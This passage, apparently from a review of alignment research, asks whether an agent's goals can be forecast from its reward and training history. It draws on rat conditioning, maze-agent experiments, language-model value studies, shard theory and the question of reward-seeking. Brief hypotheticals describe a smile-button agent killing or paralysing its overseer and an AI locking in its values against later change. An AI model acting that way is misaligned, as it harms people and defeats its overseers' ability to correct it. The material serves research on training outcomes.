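The researchers could predict which rats would approach the lever (sign-trackers) and which would go to the food tray (goal-trackers), because they had bred two lines of rats over many generations for how actively they explored new places. They also measured dopamine, a chemical that helps the brain learn from rewards. In sign-trackers, dopamine release gradually shifted from the arrival of the food to the appearance of the lever, much as expected under a learning rule based on unexpected reward, but in goal-trackers it did not. A drug that blocks dopamine prevented rats from learning to approach the lever but not from learning to go to the tray.

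This is probably the clearest evidence from animals against the strong form of premise 3. The cue, the food and the timing were the same for every rat, but whether a rat was drawn to the lever depended on its heredity. Someone who knew the rat's ancestry could have predicted the difference.

### Whether the rat still wants the food

A rat that presses a lever for food might do so because it wants the food or because it has formed a habit of pressing in that cage. In 1981, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson published a way to tell the two apart. They trained rats to press a lever for one kind of pellet and gave them another kind for free. They then made some of the rats ill after eating the pellet they had worked for, and others ill after eating the free one. They put the rats back with the lever and counted the presses.

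The rats got no food during this test, so they could not learn on the spot that pressing now led to something nasty. This let the experimenters see what the rats had learned earlier. Rats that had been put off the pellet they earned by pressing pressed less than rats that had been put off the free pellet. They must have known which food their pressing produced and combined this with their new dislike of it. This is good evidence that the food was their goal.

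The result depends on how the rats had earned the pellets. In 1983 Dickinson, Nicholas and Adams compared a ratio schedule, which gives food after a certain number of presses, with an interval schedule, which gives food for the first press after a certain time has passed. Rats trained on the ratio schedule pressed less once the experimenters had made them dislike the food, but rats trained on the interval schedule went on pressing about as much as rats that still liked it.

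One explanation is that the schedules differ in how clearly they connect effort with food. If food comes after every tenth press, a rat that goes from 20 to 40 presses a minute doubles its food from two pellets to four. If food becomes available once a minute, the same extra effort gains it almost nothing. A rat on the interval schedule therefore has less chance to notice that its food depends on its pressing. Adams had also found that rats can become insensitive to a spoiled food after long practice, even when they were sensitive to it earlier.

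The two schedules are different reward functions, so this is not a case of one reward producing two goals. But each can be described in one sentence, and both reward the same action with the same food. The length of those descriptions gives no reason to expect that a rat trained on one schedule would work for the food while a rat trained on the other would act out of habit.

### From animals to artificial networks

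The Rescorla–Wagner rule applies more directly to artificial learners than the experiments do. A program can predict reward by adding up one number for each feature that is present. If it adjusts those numbers by gradient descent on the squared error, ½(λ − ΣV)², the slope of the error with respect to each number is −(λ − ΣV). Each step therefore changes the number by a small constant times (λ − ΣV), which is the Rescorla–Wagner rule with αβ as the step size. Such a program will show blocking in the example with the tone and the light, whether or not rats do.

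Most modern networks have many layers, so each update also changes the features that the network detects, and the example's arithmetic doesn't hold exactly. Still, a critic that estimates future reward learns from a similar error, and with a baseline subtracted, a fully expected reward hardly changes the policy. We should therefore expect correlates of reward to compete in networks too, and the order of training to matter, as it did for Brown and Young's maze agents. The rule has also inspired a model for forecasting the choices of artificial agents.

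A newly created network has no evolved feeding behaviour, such as digging for roots or cracking open shells, to drift toward. It also learns differently. A pig that wastes time with its coins gets less food, but its brain evidently doesn't correct this. If a network trained by policy gradient began wasting time and its return fell as a result, further training would tend to make the wasteful actions less likely. Developers who see an artificial agent get steadily worse under a fixed reward should therefore look for a different cause.

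Networks do have predispositions of another kind, namely their inductive biases and, in language models, whatever they have already learned from text. Breland and Breland's warning against treating animals as blank slates therefore applies to networks too. But instincts were selected for survival and reproduction, while a language model's starting tendencies come from predicting text, so we can't infer those tendencies from an animal's instinct to root or to wash food.

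Differences between individual animals also do not correspond neatly to differences between artificial agents. Flagel's two lines of rats differed in their genes, which is more like a difference in network design than in random seed. Reynolds's pigeons may have differed in both genes and earlier experience. Artificial agents allow a cleaner comparison. The agents that Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained to find a yellow line differed only in their seeds, so a split like the one between Reynolds's birds does not require a difference in ancestry.

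The test with spoiled food is harder to apply to artificial agents, because the agent must be able to learn about the food separately from the action. A rat can get ill from the food in another cage and use what it learned when it returns to the lever. Similarly, if developers retrain a planner's separate reward model to give coins no value, the planner will stop seeking coins. An ordinary policy network has no separate reward model to retrain, so researchers can't run this test on it, even if its behaviour in every other test suggests that it was pursuing the coin.

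## Forecasting an agent's goals from its training history

Researchers can control an artificial agent's history much more closely than an animal's, because they can copy a trained network and then train each copy differently. Brown and Young used this approach to test whether someone who knows an agent's history can forecast what it will pursue. The agents' reward functions were equally simple and differed only in which object earned the reward.

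### 298 agents in the same kind of maze

Each maze was an eight-by-eight grid with a new layout of walls every episode. The agent saw it as an image and had 200 steps to reach an object. The 12 training objects combined three colours (black, red and blue) with four shapes (cross, diamond, plus and ring). Brown and Young trained one agent on each object for 3 million steps. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained each copy for another 3 million steps on a different one of the eight red and black objects, which produced 96 agents. For each of those eight objects, 12 agents finished on the same reward function after starting on different objects.

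The other 190 agents trained with a *distractor* in some of their mazes, an object that earned nothing. In total there were 298 agents.

Brown and Young added the color green and two new shapes, a circle and a hollow diamond, which brought the number of test objects to 24. They put each of the 276 possible pairs of objects into mazes and ran each agent for 100 episodes per pair. They recorded how often each agent reached each object first and how often it ran out of time without reaching either.

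### What the agents preferred

Training on red crosses gives an agent no reason to prefer a black ring to a blue plus, so its choices between unfamiliar objects could have been inconsistent. To check, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and assumed that the chance of reaching A before B depends only on the difference between their scores. This replaces 276 comparisons with 24 numbers, but no set of scores can describe an agent that favours A over B, B over C and C over A. They fitted the scores to three quarters of an agent's pairs and used them to predict the rest. Excluding near-ties, the agent reached the higher-scoring object more often in 89.73% of the held-out pairs. The agents had therefore learned fairly consistent rankings of objects, including unfamiliar ones.

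The rankings depended on which features were salient to the network. An agent trained on red crosses chose crosses much more often than red things, while an agent trained on red diamonds chose red things and had only a weak preference for diamonds. On average, shape influenced the agents' choices more than colour did. Black was the weakest training feature, probably because the maze walls were also black.

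Early preferences often survived later training. One agent, trained first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross, learned to value crosses but still had a strong preference for blue objects and diamonds compared with an agent trained only on red crosses. The second stage contained nothing blue for the agent to pursue by mistake, so there was little pressure to unlearn the old preference.

When the two training objects shared a feature, the agents came to value that feature more and learned less about the new feature. An agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross ended up with a stronger preference for red and a much weaker preference for crosses than it would have had without the first stage. The reward curves suggest that such agents had little left to learn in the second stage, much like animals that show blocking. Most agents did badly for a while after the rewarded object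 changed, but some succeeded from the start because the new object had a feature they already pursued.

The order of the stages matters when the objects share a feature. Agents often valued crosses much less if the cross came second. Brown and Young saw no strong effect of order when the objects had nothing in common.

### Latent policy gradients

To turn these patterns into forecasts, Brown and Young simulate the training of a much simpler agent, with ten parameters instead of the 4.8 million in their networks. They call the method *latent policy gradients* because it applies policy-gradient training to a few hidden, or latent, variables.

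1. Describe each object by a list φ with one entry for each of the four colours and six shapes. A red cross has a 1 for red, a 1 for cross and 0 everywhere else.

2. Give the simulated agent ten adjustable numbers, w. A *salience matrix* S converts them into a value for each feature, written Sw. The entries on the diagonal of S set how quickly the agent learns about each feature. The other entries allow for spillover, in which training on one feature raises or lowers the value of another.

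3. Add up the values of an object's features to get the value of the object:

   v = φ · Sw

4. Convert values into choices with the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The agent reaches a lone object with probability σ(v). If it reaches one of two objects, it reaches A with probability σ(v_A − v_B).

5. Simulate training by moving w in small steps in the direction that most increases

   J = p + τ h(p)

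   where p is the probability of reaching the rewarded object and h(p) is its entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is highest when p is one half.

6. If there is another stage, begin it with the w that the last stage produced.

The entropy term stops the value from growing forever. Without it, a higher v would always bring p a little closer to 1. With it, the slope of J is

∇J = (1 − τv) × σ(v)(1 − σ(v)) × Sᵀφ

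which is zero when v = 1/τ. Training on an object therefore pushes its value toward 1/τ and then stops.

Many different settings of w give the rewarded object a value of 1/τ. Together they form a flat surface in the space of possible settings, and because every step goes in the direction Sᵀφ, at right angles to that surface, training moves w to the nearest point on it. Mathematicians call this a projection:

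new w = w + [(1/τ − v) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] × Sᵀφ

The nearest point changes w the least, so the new stage changes only what it needs to. The size of the change depends on the difference between 1/τ and the object's current value, just as learning in the Rescorla–Wagner rule depends on how much of the reward is still unexpected.

### A worked forecast

Suppose S has no spillover, every colour has salience 1, every shape has salience 2, w starts at zero, and 1/τ = 5. An agent trains on a red cross. The direction Sᵀφ is 1 for red and 2 for cross, so its squared length is 1 + 4 = 5. The value has to rise from 0 to 5, so training adds 5/5 = 1 times this direction to w, which becomes 1 for red and 2 for cross. Multiplying by S again gives a value of 1 for red and 4 for cross. Cross gets four times as much value as red because salience counts twice, once when training changes w and once when w produces a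 value.

We can now forecast a choice the agent never faced in training, between a black cross worth 4 and a red ring worth 1. The difference is 3, so if the agent reaches one of them, it reaches the black cross about 95% of the time.

If the same agent is then trained on a red ring, the object starts with a value of 1 because it is red, so its value only has to rise by 4. The change in w is 4/5 of the direction Sᵀφ, or 0.8 for red and 1.6 for ring. Red is now worth 1.8 and ring 3.2. Cross is still worth 4 because the second stage didn't involve crosses. Although the agent's most recent reward was for reaching a ring, it still chooses a black cross over a black ring about 69% of the time.

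| Training | Value of red | Value of cross | Value of ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Red ring | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Red cross, then red ring | 1.8 | 4 | 3.2 |
| Red ring, then red cross | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4 |

This small example reproduces most of what the real agents did. The cross keeps its value, red gains value because it appears twice, and the ring gets a value of 3.2 instead of the 4 it would have had without the earlier training. Reversing the order of the stages reverses the preference between crosses and rings. If the second object had been a blue ring, it would have started with no value, and the order would have made no difference.

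A distractor changes what the agent learns without changing the reward function. Suppose each maze contains a red cross that earns the reward and a red ring that doesn't. The simulated training raises the value of the cross's features in proportion to 1 − p(cross) and lowers the value of the ring's features in proportion to p(ring), where p is the probability that the agent reaches that object. Both objects are red, so the net change in red's value is proportional to the probability that the agent reaches neither. Once the agent reliably reaches one of them, red stops gaining value, and further training favours the cross over the ring.

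For the real forecasts, Brown and Young estimated S and τ from the agents' choices. Their 1/τ is about 1.4, so the simulated agents reach a lone training object about 81% of the time and have milder preferences than the agent in the example. The example gave colour a strength of 1 and shape a strength of 4. On the same scale, the estimated strengths are 8.9 for cross, 6.1 for ring and plus, 4.8 for blue, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for diamond and 1.6 for black. Red falls between diamond and cross, which is consistent with the behaviour of the agents that followed the colour of a red diamond but the shape of a red cross.

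### How accurate the forecasts were

Brown and Young compared their method with several simpler ones, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the forecast and observed frequencies. A lower divergence means a better forecast. The middle column shows the results when they fitted each method to all 298 agents. The last column shows the results when they fitted each method only to agents with one training stage and then forecast the choices of agents with two.

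| Method | Fitted to all agents | Fitted to one stage, tested on two |
|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.1513 | 0.1851 |
| Ignores the order of the stages | 0.1534 | 0.2018 |
| No spillover between features | 0.1765 | 0.2069 |
| Uses only the last stage | 0.2041 | 0.2644 |
| Equal probability for each outcome | 0.3679 | 0.3776 |

The forecasts that used only the last stage were clearly worse. Someone working from the final reward function would make those same forecasts, even with a good estimate of salience, so the result counts against the claim in premise 3 that an agent's history makes no difference.

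The order of the stages seems to matter much less. Knowing which objects an agent trained on, but not their order, reduces the loss from 0.2041 to 0.1534, and adding the order reduces it only to 0.1513. When Brown and Young held out a quarter of the training histories at a time, the loss was 0.1554 without the order and 0.1532 with it, with standard errors of about 0.003. The worked example suggests one reason the difference is small. A forecaster who didn't know the order would have to assign cross and ring equal values and would forecast 50% instead of 69%. This error is modest and arises only in two-stage histories with a shared feature.

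But the last column of the table is a fairer test of whether order matters, because both methods estimate salience only from agents with one stage. Order can't affect those agents, so the methods start from the same estimates and differ only in how they combine two stages. Here the method that uses order has a clearer lead. When the methods are fitted to all the agents, the order-blind method's salience estimates can probably shift to compensate for ignoring order.

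Brown and Young's method also correctly forecast which of two objects an agent reached more often for 87.71% of pairs when they counted episodes that ended at neither object, and for 79.03% when they left those episodes out. The second figure is more comparable to the 89.73% from scores fitted to each agent's own choices, since those scores also predict a choice between two objects. A forecaster who knows only the training history therefore does noticeably worse than someone who has watched the agent choose, though far better than chance.

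Part of the remaining error comes from treating an object's value as the sum of its features' values. The loss is 0.1247 even when Brown and Young fit feature values directly to each agent's choices, but it falls to 0.0921 when they give each whole object its own value. Evidently, a red cross is sometimes worth more or less to an agent than the value of red plus the value of cross.

### What the forecast needs besides the reward function

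All the agents earned +1 for reaching the rewarded object, so a forecaster could not use the form of the reward function to predict how one agent would differ from another. The differences came from what the rewarded object looked like, what else was in the maze, and what the agent had trained on before. A forecaster also needed to know which features to include in φ. Those features were easy to list for these mazes because the researchers had designed every object from a colour and a shape, but nobody has such a list for the things a language model might come to value.

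Salience had to be measured on other agents, and running 298 agents on 276 pairs for 100 episodes each takes more than 8 million episodes. Brown and Young also fitted the method to agents with one stage and forecast those with two, which suggests that developers could use less compute by measuring salience on short histories and using it to forecast longer ones. When they fitted the method only to agents trained without distractors, it worked about as well on agents trained with them.

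Measurements from one kind of learner may not apply to another. The agents that Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained often seemed to prefer colour to shape, the opposite of the usual preference in these mazes. These agents used a different network and saw smaller images, and their goal was yellow, which appears in two of an image's colour channels instead of one. Someone who used the salience matrix from one experiment to forecast the other would probably have made confident but wrong predictions.

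Brown and Young used one network design, one training algorithm and one type of maze, and no agent's training had more than two stages. They also trained only one agent on each history. They argue that having many similar histories partly makes up for this, and an average over dozens of agents should be fairly reliable. But other maze agents have changed their preferences when only the random seed changed, so a surprising choice by one agent could be due to its history or to its seed.

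### Language models with different histories

Developers usually train a language model in several stages after it has learned to predict text. They often begin with supervised fine-tuning, which teaches the model to imitate example answers. They may then use reinforcement learning or direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the model more likely to give the better of two answers. Several studies have examined whether what a model learns early persists through later stages.

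In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used survey questions on which the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different answers. They fine-tuned copies of one model on different mixtures of the two groups' answers, so that some copies nearly always sided with Democrats and others with Republicans. They then trained each copy further. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on an even mixture removed whatever preference a copy had. DPO on an even mixture left most of the preference in place, and in some sequences that included reinforcement learning, no mixture removed a strong preference.

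Training that ended with reinforcement learning also exaggerated imbalances in the data less than training that ended with another method. The researchers suggest this may be because their algorithm, GRPO, samples several answers to a question and compares their rewards. If the model nearly always gives the same answer, the rewards barely differ and the model learns little. The same weakness might explain why reinforcement learning sometimes failed to remove a strong preference. The mechanism would differ from the one in the mazes, where the new object already had some value, but in both cases an established preference would reduce learning in the later stage.

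Training history also affected how models with similar answers responded to further training. Some models had started on the Republican side and finished on the Democratic side after three stages, while others had both started and finished on the Democratic side. When the researchers fine-tuned both groups on Republican answers, the models that had started on the Republican side changed an average of 83% of the answers that could have changed, compared with 28% for the others. Testing the models' opinions before this fine-tuning would not have revealed the difference.

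Early values may also persist because later training doesn't oppose them. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked models' positions on topics such as immigration throughout training. Supervised fine-tuning set these positions, often very early, and later preference training usually changed them little. The preferred and rejected answers in the standard preference data tended to take similar positions, so training didn't clearly favor any position. When Bhatia and colleagues created data in which the two answers clearly differed in values, preference training could change the models' positions, and the result depended on the algorithm.

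A salience matrix for language models would have to show which values change together. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained models on 49 values one at a time and measured how each affected 66 values. They then tried to predict these effects from how similar the values were. Similarity between written descriptions of the values barely predicted the effects (correlation 0.05). Similarity between the model's internal activity when it read answers supporting or opposing each value predicted them much better (correlation up to 0.45). So reading a description of the value a model is trained on gives a forecaster little idea which other values will change. The internal similarities were much alike across four models from two families (average correlation 0.84), so measurements on one language model may apply to others better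 than the conflicting results on colour and shape suggest.

Reading the training data is also not enough to forecast much. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested how well forecasters could predict whether supervised fine-tuning on a given data set would make a model more prone to faults such as flattery or deception. A forecaster's score was the probability of rating a random case in which the fault increased as riskier than a random case in which it didn't, so guessing gives 0.5. Leading language models that read samples of the data scored between 0.48 and 0.65. The study didn't test reinforcement learning.

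A simple statistical model scored 0.80 on data sets and stronger models that it had not been fitted to. It combined four numbers: how often a given fault had emerged in earlier training runs, how consistently the new data encouraged that fault, how strongly the data encouraged misbehaviour in general, and how often the model being trained already showed the fault beforehand. When Chen and colleagues gave a language model the same four numbers, it ranked the cases nearly as well, scoring 0.785, but its probabilities were less accurate.

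## Shard theory: one reward, many motivations

Brown and Young's method gave each colour and shape a single value for each agent, which assumes that the agent wants the same things in every maze. If an agent wants different things in different situations, it has no single goal to forecast. Premise 4 is that this doesn't happen, but according to shard theory it is the normal result of training, even when the reward is simple.

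Quintin Pope and Alexander Turner proposed shard theory in 2022, mainly to explain human values. CHAI, the research centre where Turner then worked, summarised it in *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022). The summary describes values as influences on decisions that earlier rewards have built and that become active in certain contexts. Each influence is called a *shard*. Pope and Turner wanted a broader word than "value" because many people feel a pull when they see a doughnut, but few would list doughnuts among their values.

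### How reward builds shards

David Udell's overview *Shard Theory* (2022) explains the mechanism with a baby and a lollipop. At first the baby's movements are mostly random. One day it happens to get a lollipop into its mouth, and the sugar triggers a reward circuit that is present from birth. This circuit detects sugar but not which of the baby's thoughts or movements led to it. Udell suggests that the circuit might follow a crude rule of strengthening whatever the brain has been computing for the last 30 seconds, apart from anything it was already computing before that.

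One of these computations might be "if there is a bright red disc in front of me, reach for it". It now runs more readily when the baby sees a red disc, and if that leads to more sugar, it gets stronger. The baby may also have been kicking, in which case reinforcement strengthens kicking too. But kicking doesn't reliably lead to sugar, so it won't keep getting stronger, and at most it might survive as a tic.

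Later, the baby cries and a parent brings a lollipop. When the red disc comes into view, the baby reaches for it, and the reward strengthens both the crying and the reaching. The baby can now start this chain of behaviour when no lollipop is in sight. In Udell's account, a typical shard is a large collection of such linked computations. He predicts that a simple learner will form many shards, because anything it can detect that helps it get a little more reward should gain some influence over its behaviour.

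To predict how many motivations a learner will have, a forecaster would need to know its learning rule. Under the Rescorla–Wagner rule, or a policy gradient with a baseline, a strong early motivation could prevent others from forming. Udell's rule has no such limit, because it strengthens recent computations whether or not the baby expected the sugar.

Motivations that form early also affect which rewards come later. For example, a Q-learning agent might begin with low estimates for every action and always choose the action with the highest estimate. In an environment without chance events, it may keep repeating the first path that earns it a reward and never try the others. People can influence their later rewards deliberately. In one of Udell's examples, a student who dislikes their own egotism turns down a prestigious law school because they expect life there to reward and strengthen that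 egotism.

As a child learns more about the world, its motivations can attach to things it understands, such as juice, instead of patterns in its vision. These motivations also shape its plans. If remembering the taste of juice has led to plans that ended in juice, that memory will come to mind more often in similar situations. The child may also have learned to seek attention from adults, and it may switch between an interesting adult and a bottle of juice.

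### The argument from human values

Pope and Turner's main evidence comes from people. CHAI gives the example of someone whose reward circuitry activates when a friend smiles. The reward strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to spend time with the friend or tell a joke. The person can end up caring about the friendship even though the circuit only has to respond to smiles.

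One reason to think that people acquire such values during their lives is that they value things that didn't exist when the human brain evolved, like photographs of their own past. In *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims*, Leon Lang tentatively accepts this argument, but suspects that evolution also gave the brain learning tendencies that would be hard to reproduce in a machine. He also lists the theory's claim that mathematically simple reward functions can sometimes reinforce complex, desired behaviour.

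If the innate circuits are simple, human values support that claim, but they also show how hard it is to predict values from rewards. Someone who knew only that babies find sugar and smiles rewarding might predict that adults would like sweets and company, but would have little reason to predict that some would collect stamps, fast for religious reasons or devote their lives to helping strangers.

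Researchers disagree about how simple the circuits are. Byrnes thinks they contain dozens of terms. He more or less agrees with shard theorists that genes can specify only the rewards, the learning algorithms and a few reactions, but he thinks these are closely entangled with what people learn. His example is disgust. The facial expression and the feeling are innate, but people learn the concept, which varies between cultures, and which situations call for disgust, so the mere thought of licking an armpit can disgust them. But the brainstem also has direct access to tastes and smells, so some things may disgust people without any learning.

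Paul Christiano, who helped develop training from human feedback, doubts that innate rewards explain so much. He thinks a lot goes on in human brains besides reinforcement learning, and that people's fear of death and desire for their children to succeed don't look like products of reward alone. Byrnes replied that the reward function has an outsized effect on what people end up wanting, though other things matter too.

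The psychologist Geoffrey Miller objects that many human values are highly heritable, which he thinks contradicts the theory's core claims. Inherited differences in reward circuits or in learning could explain that heritability, much as breeding affected whether rats approached a lever or a food tray. If so, a forecaster would also have to know about those differences.

ErisApprentice (2024) finds in *Shard Theory* that shard theory's emphasis on context fits what psychologists know about conditioning, but that the theory leaves out top-down influences. For instance, a person who becomes vegetarian after reading a book may change what they eat at home, at work and on holiday all at once, without a separate reward in each place. If people often change this way, their motivations are more unified than the lollipop story suggests.

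### A smile button and a diamond maker

Turner used a smile-button scenario to show what the theory implies for AI. A developer trains a large pretrained network that acts in the real world and in simulations. Someone watches the agent through a webcam, which it doesn't know about at first, and presses a reward button whenever the agent makes them smile. Training continues until the agent is generally intelligent.

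Turner discusses two forecasts made by other people. In one, the agent kills the person and presses the button forever. In the other, it paralyses the person's face into a smile. Both assume the agent will have one dominant goal, an assumption Turner considers speculative. He expects the agent to have a range of motivations that become active in different situations, such as a motivation to tell a joke when someone is nearby.

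He also gave 80% odds that it is very hard to train an agent that, after reflecting on its values, cares only about quantities people commonly think of, such as diamonds, happy people or reward. The trained agent might also care, for example, about how often it has to look at a cube in a blue room. Wentworth disagreed because he expects training to favour a few compact goals. The reward rule takes one sentence to state, but informed people have made several incompatible forecasts from it, and nobody has trained an agent with it to test them.

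Turner's *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022) describes how a developer might train an AI to have a chosen motivation. The developer wants the AI to make lots of diamonds, a goal that avoids the complexity of human values. The aim is only to find out whether training can instil a chosen goal, so Turner would count the story as a success even if the AI killed everyone, as long as it made the diamonds.

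The first step is to get the AI to value diamonds more than other things early in training. The AI then has to keep doing so until it can reflect on its own values and protect them from change. Turner expects the agent to have several motivations and to settle on a compromise between them that still includes many diamonds. He isn't trying to produce an agent that cares only about diamonds, which he thinks would be extremely hard.

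Nate Soares, another alignment researcher, replied in *Contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer* (2022) that an agent trained only on diamonds would never learn to think well. The developer would have to add tasks that require thought, and the rewards for those tasks could create other goals. Even the training on diamonds might produce an interest in glittering things, in stones cut in a certain style, or in being near diamonds rather than increasing their number.

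Turner asked why such interests would replace the interest in diamonds instead of existing alongside it. He agreed that the right motivation might not form properly and called this one of the main ways his story could fail, but he thought fairly simple interventions might prevent it. Small agents have shown both outcomes. The CoinRun agent mostly ignored the coin, while many of Brown and Young's agents valued both colour and shape. Neither result shows which outcome to expect with diamonds.

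*Shard theory alignment requires magic* adds a timing problem. The right motivation has to form before the agent can lock in its values, and nobody knows how to make sure it does.

### A forecast about a mouse and its cheese

The best test of shard theory as a forecasting tool used one of the mice that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five region at the upper right of the maze, and the mouse received a reward of 10 for reaching it. Turner registered a forecast before seeing how the mouse behaved when the cheese was elsewhere. He expected it to go sometimes to the cheese and sometimes to the corner region. He also expected it to seek cheese more strongly once it was in that region, because that is where training had most often rewarded cheese-seeking.

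Since the mouse had to reach the corner region and then find the cheese, training strengthened both behaviours. Turner compared his forecast with the assumption that an agent learns a goal picked at random from all those that fit its training. Most such goals would involve neither the cheese nor the corner in new mazes, so the assumption would have given the mouse's actual behaviour a very low probability.

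In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), including Turner, examined about 5,000 mazes in which the paths to the cheese and the corner forked. The mouse went to the cheese in 71.4% of them. A statistical model predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy, making over a third fewer errors than always guessing "cheese" would. The model used only three measurements: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, and the number of steps from the fork to the cheese.

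The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese mattered even after the researchers accounted for the number of steps. Cheese just behind a wall may be two squares away in a straight line but 30 steps away by the shortest path. An agent that weighed a fixed value of cheese against the delay in reaching it would respond only to the number of steps. Mini and colleagues conclude that the mouse pursues several goals depending on the context, and that seeing cheese nearby makes it more likely to go for it.

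They also looked inside the network, which has 3.5 million parameters. About halfway through, its activity forms 128 grids of numbers, called channels, and 11 of these tracked the position of the cheese. When the researchers replaced the numbers in those 11 channels with numbers the network produced for a maze with cheese elsewhere, the mouse's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes. It changed in 11% when the replacement numbers came from a maze with cheese in the same place.

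Mini and colleagues could often send the mouse toward a place they had chosen by raising a single number in one channel, though the mouse sometimes ignored the change, just as it sometimes ignored real cheese. Moving the cheese itself worked better than any of these edits, so other parts of the network that they didn't find probably also direct the mouse toward cheese.

Turner's forecast was right about the mixture of behaviours, but people could make a similar forecast without shard theory. In *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*, Turner, Mini and Grietzer (2023) invited readers to predict the team's findings before publication. One reader, who had already heard a little about the results, expected the mouse to head for the top right unless it was near the cheese, and thought straight-line distance would matter. Another expected it to go for the cheese within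 some distance and for the corner beyond that. Both reasoned from what this type of network can easily learn. Langosco and colleagues had already found that mice trained this way rely partly on location.

Forecasts about the inside of the network varied more. One question was whether the mouse would turn out to have a single goal that it plans for, several goals that depend on context, or something stranger. The second reader gave a 0.5% probability to a single goal and 99% to something stranger.

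The results don't rule out a single goal. The mouse might put some value on being near the corner and a fixed value on cheese, and prefer rewards that come sooner. The researchers considered this and doubted it would fit the data, partly because of the effect of straight-line distance. A more complicated goal could include that distance, but it would start to look like a list of the mouse's past choices. The mouse might also be worse at finding a route to distant cheese, as the second reader expected. Some of its trips to the corner would then come from limited skill and wouldn't be evidence of a second goal.

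Even if the mouse has several motivations, they may not correspond to separate parts of the network. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* builds on the study of the mouse and finds that the agent's channels do not specialize. A uniform change to the numbers in a channel could redirect the agent to a different target.

Brown and Young's agents, by contrast, ranked objects fairly consistently, which makes them look more like agents with one goal. But each comparison averaged many episodes in different mazes. Averaging can hide the effect of distance, so these agents' choices may also have depended on which object was nearby.

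### What the theory leaves undefined

Nobody has given an exact definition of a shard or a procedure for finding all the shards in a trained network. The theory also doesn't specify how strongly each shard affects the agent's plans, or how their effects combine when several are active. Without these details, almost any mixture of behaviour can seem to confirm the theory.

Lang points out a problem with the usual definition, in which shards consist of computations that were useful for getting reward in the past. An agent may do something useless just before it receives a reward, and training will strengthen that action too. The action isn't part of a shard under this definition, but it still affects what the agent does. Lang also finds it hard to derive from the definition any testable, non-obvious prediction about ordinary policy-gradient agents. He notes that Turner himself has said it may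 have been a mistake to call shard theory a theory.

Turner's defence is that a forecast can be precise enough to check even if the ideas behind it are informal. The maze forecast fits that description. But other people would find it hard to make similar forecasts, because shard theory has no formula for deriving shards from rewards. Brown and Young's method provides one for a single kind of maze, but it leaves out context, the part of shard theory that conflicts with premise 4.

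Some of the theory's claims don't depend on shards existing. Lang fully agrees, for example, that an agent's behaviour depends on the whole training process, including its initial parameters, the learning algorithm, the order of its tasks and its environment. The maze experiments support this whether or not the agents have shards. People may also learn most of their values during their lives, even if those values don't take the form of shards.

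Shard theorists sometimes also claim, with much weaker support, that a network's design has little effect on the values it learns. A critic of the theory pointed to networks trained to add numbers that wrap around, like the hours on a clock. The networks represent numbers as waves of different frequencies. One design used three to five main frequencies, while another used up to 50. Networks of the same design also learned different frequencies when only the random seed changed. These are differences in method rather than values, but they make it risky to assume that two networks will learn the same thing from the same training.

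The theory's most ambitious claim is that developers could learn to choose rewards and training sequences that reliably produce the values they want. Udell describes this as the aim of the research and says that, judging by base rates, the attempt will probably fail.

### Whether shards merge into one goal

An agent that starts with many motivations may not keep them all. Suppose a person has a craving for sweets and a wish to be healthy. The chance of acting on each is proportional to e raised to the power of its strength, so if both strengths are 2, the person acts on each half the time. The wish to be healthy leads the person to avoid sweet shops, so the craving is rarely rewarded and stays at 2. If the wish to be healthy rises to 5, the person acts on the craving only about 5% of the time. Shard theorists expect that motivations that involve planning will gain control in this way.

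Shards can also compromise. Udell compares how capable shards interact to a negotiation. Someone who alternates between binge drinking and carefully avoiding bars has not reached a stable compromise between two motivations. With perfect negotiation, the person would behave roughly as if they had one goal that combined everything their shards favoured. Turner accepts that many agents made of shards would end up like this. Lang thinks this is plausible but goes far beyond the evidence and what the theory has formally worked out.

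If this happened, premise 4 would be true of an agent that had reflected enough, but its goal would still be hard to predict from the reward function. The compromise would depend on which shards had formed during training and how strong they were at the time. Lang adds that once an agent has only a few goals left, even a small change to one of them could have an enormous effect on its behaviour.

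*What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents* (2026) raises the possibility that the theory describes only an intermediate stage, before the more goal-directed shards take over. Many language models now write out their reasoning before they act, which gives researchers a new but imperfect way to look for competing motivations in a capable agent.

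## Whether trained agents come to want reward itself

Training might also make an agent want reward itself, which premise 5 rules out. A *reward-seeker* is an agent that wants the number its reward function returns, not just the things that accompanied it in training. It represents its reward or its *grader*, the process that scores its work, and acts on its beliefs about what will earn reward.

### Why an agent might never want reward

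Many researchers expected capable agents to want reward, partly because textbooks describe the agent's task as maximizing it. Alexander Turner argued against this in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). His argument starts from the fact that reward only scales the updates in policy gradient methods. We therefore can't conclude from the definition of reinforcement learning that a trained network pursues reward.

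Turner then imagines a robot that learns to put rubbish in a bin while a person presses a reward button each time it succeeds. When it succeeds, its network is processing the rubbish, the bin and its own arm, so the updates strengthen computations about those things. They could strengthen a plan to get reward only if the robot was already thinking about reward at that moment. If the room is blue, the robot could in principle tidy up in order to see a blue wall, but nobody expects it to learn that goal. Turner sees no more reason to expect the robot to think about reward early in training than to expect it to think about the wall.

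Later the robot may find out that the button changes its network. By then, Turner argued, it would already care about tidying. It could foresee that pressing the button would turn it into a robot that presses buttons instead of tidying, so it would avoid the button. He concluded that agents trained this way would not come to value reward as their main goal, though he expected them to value it weakly, the way many people value pleasure.

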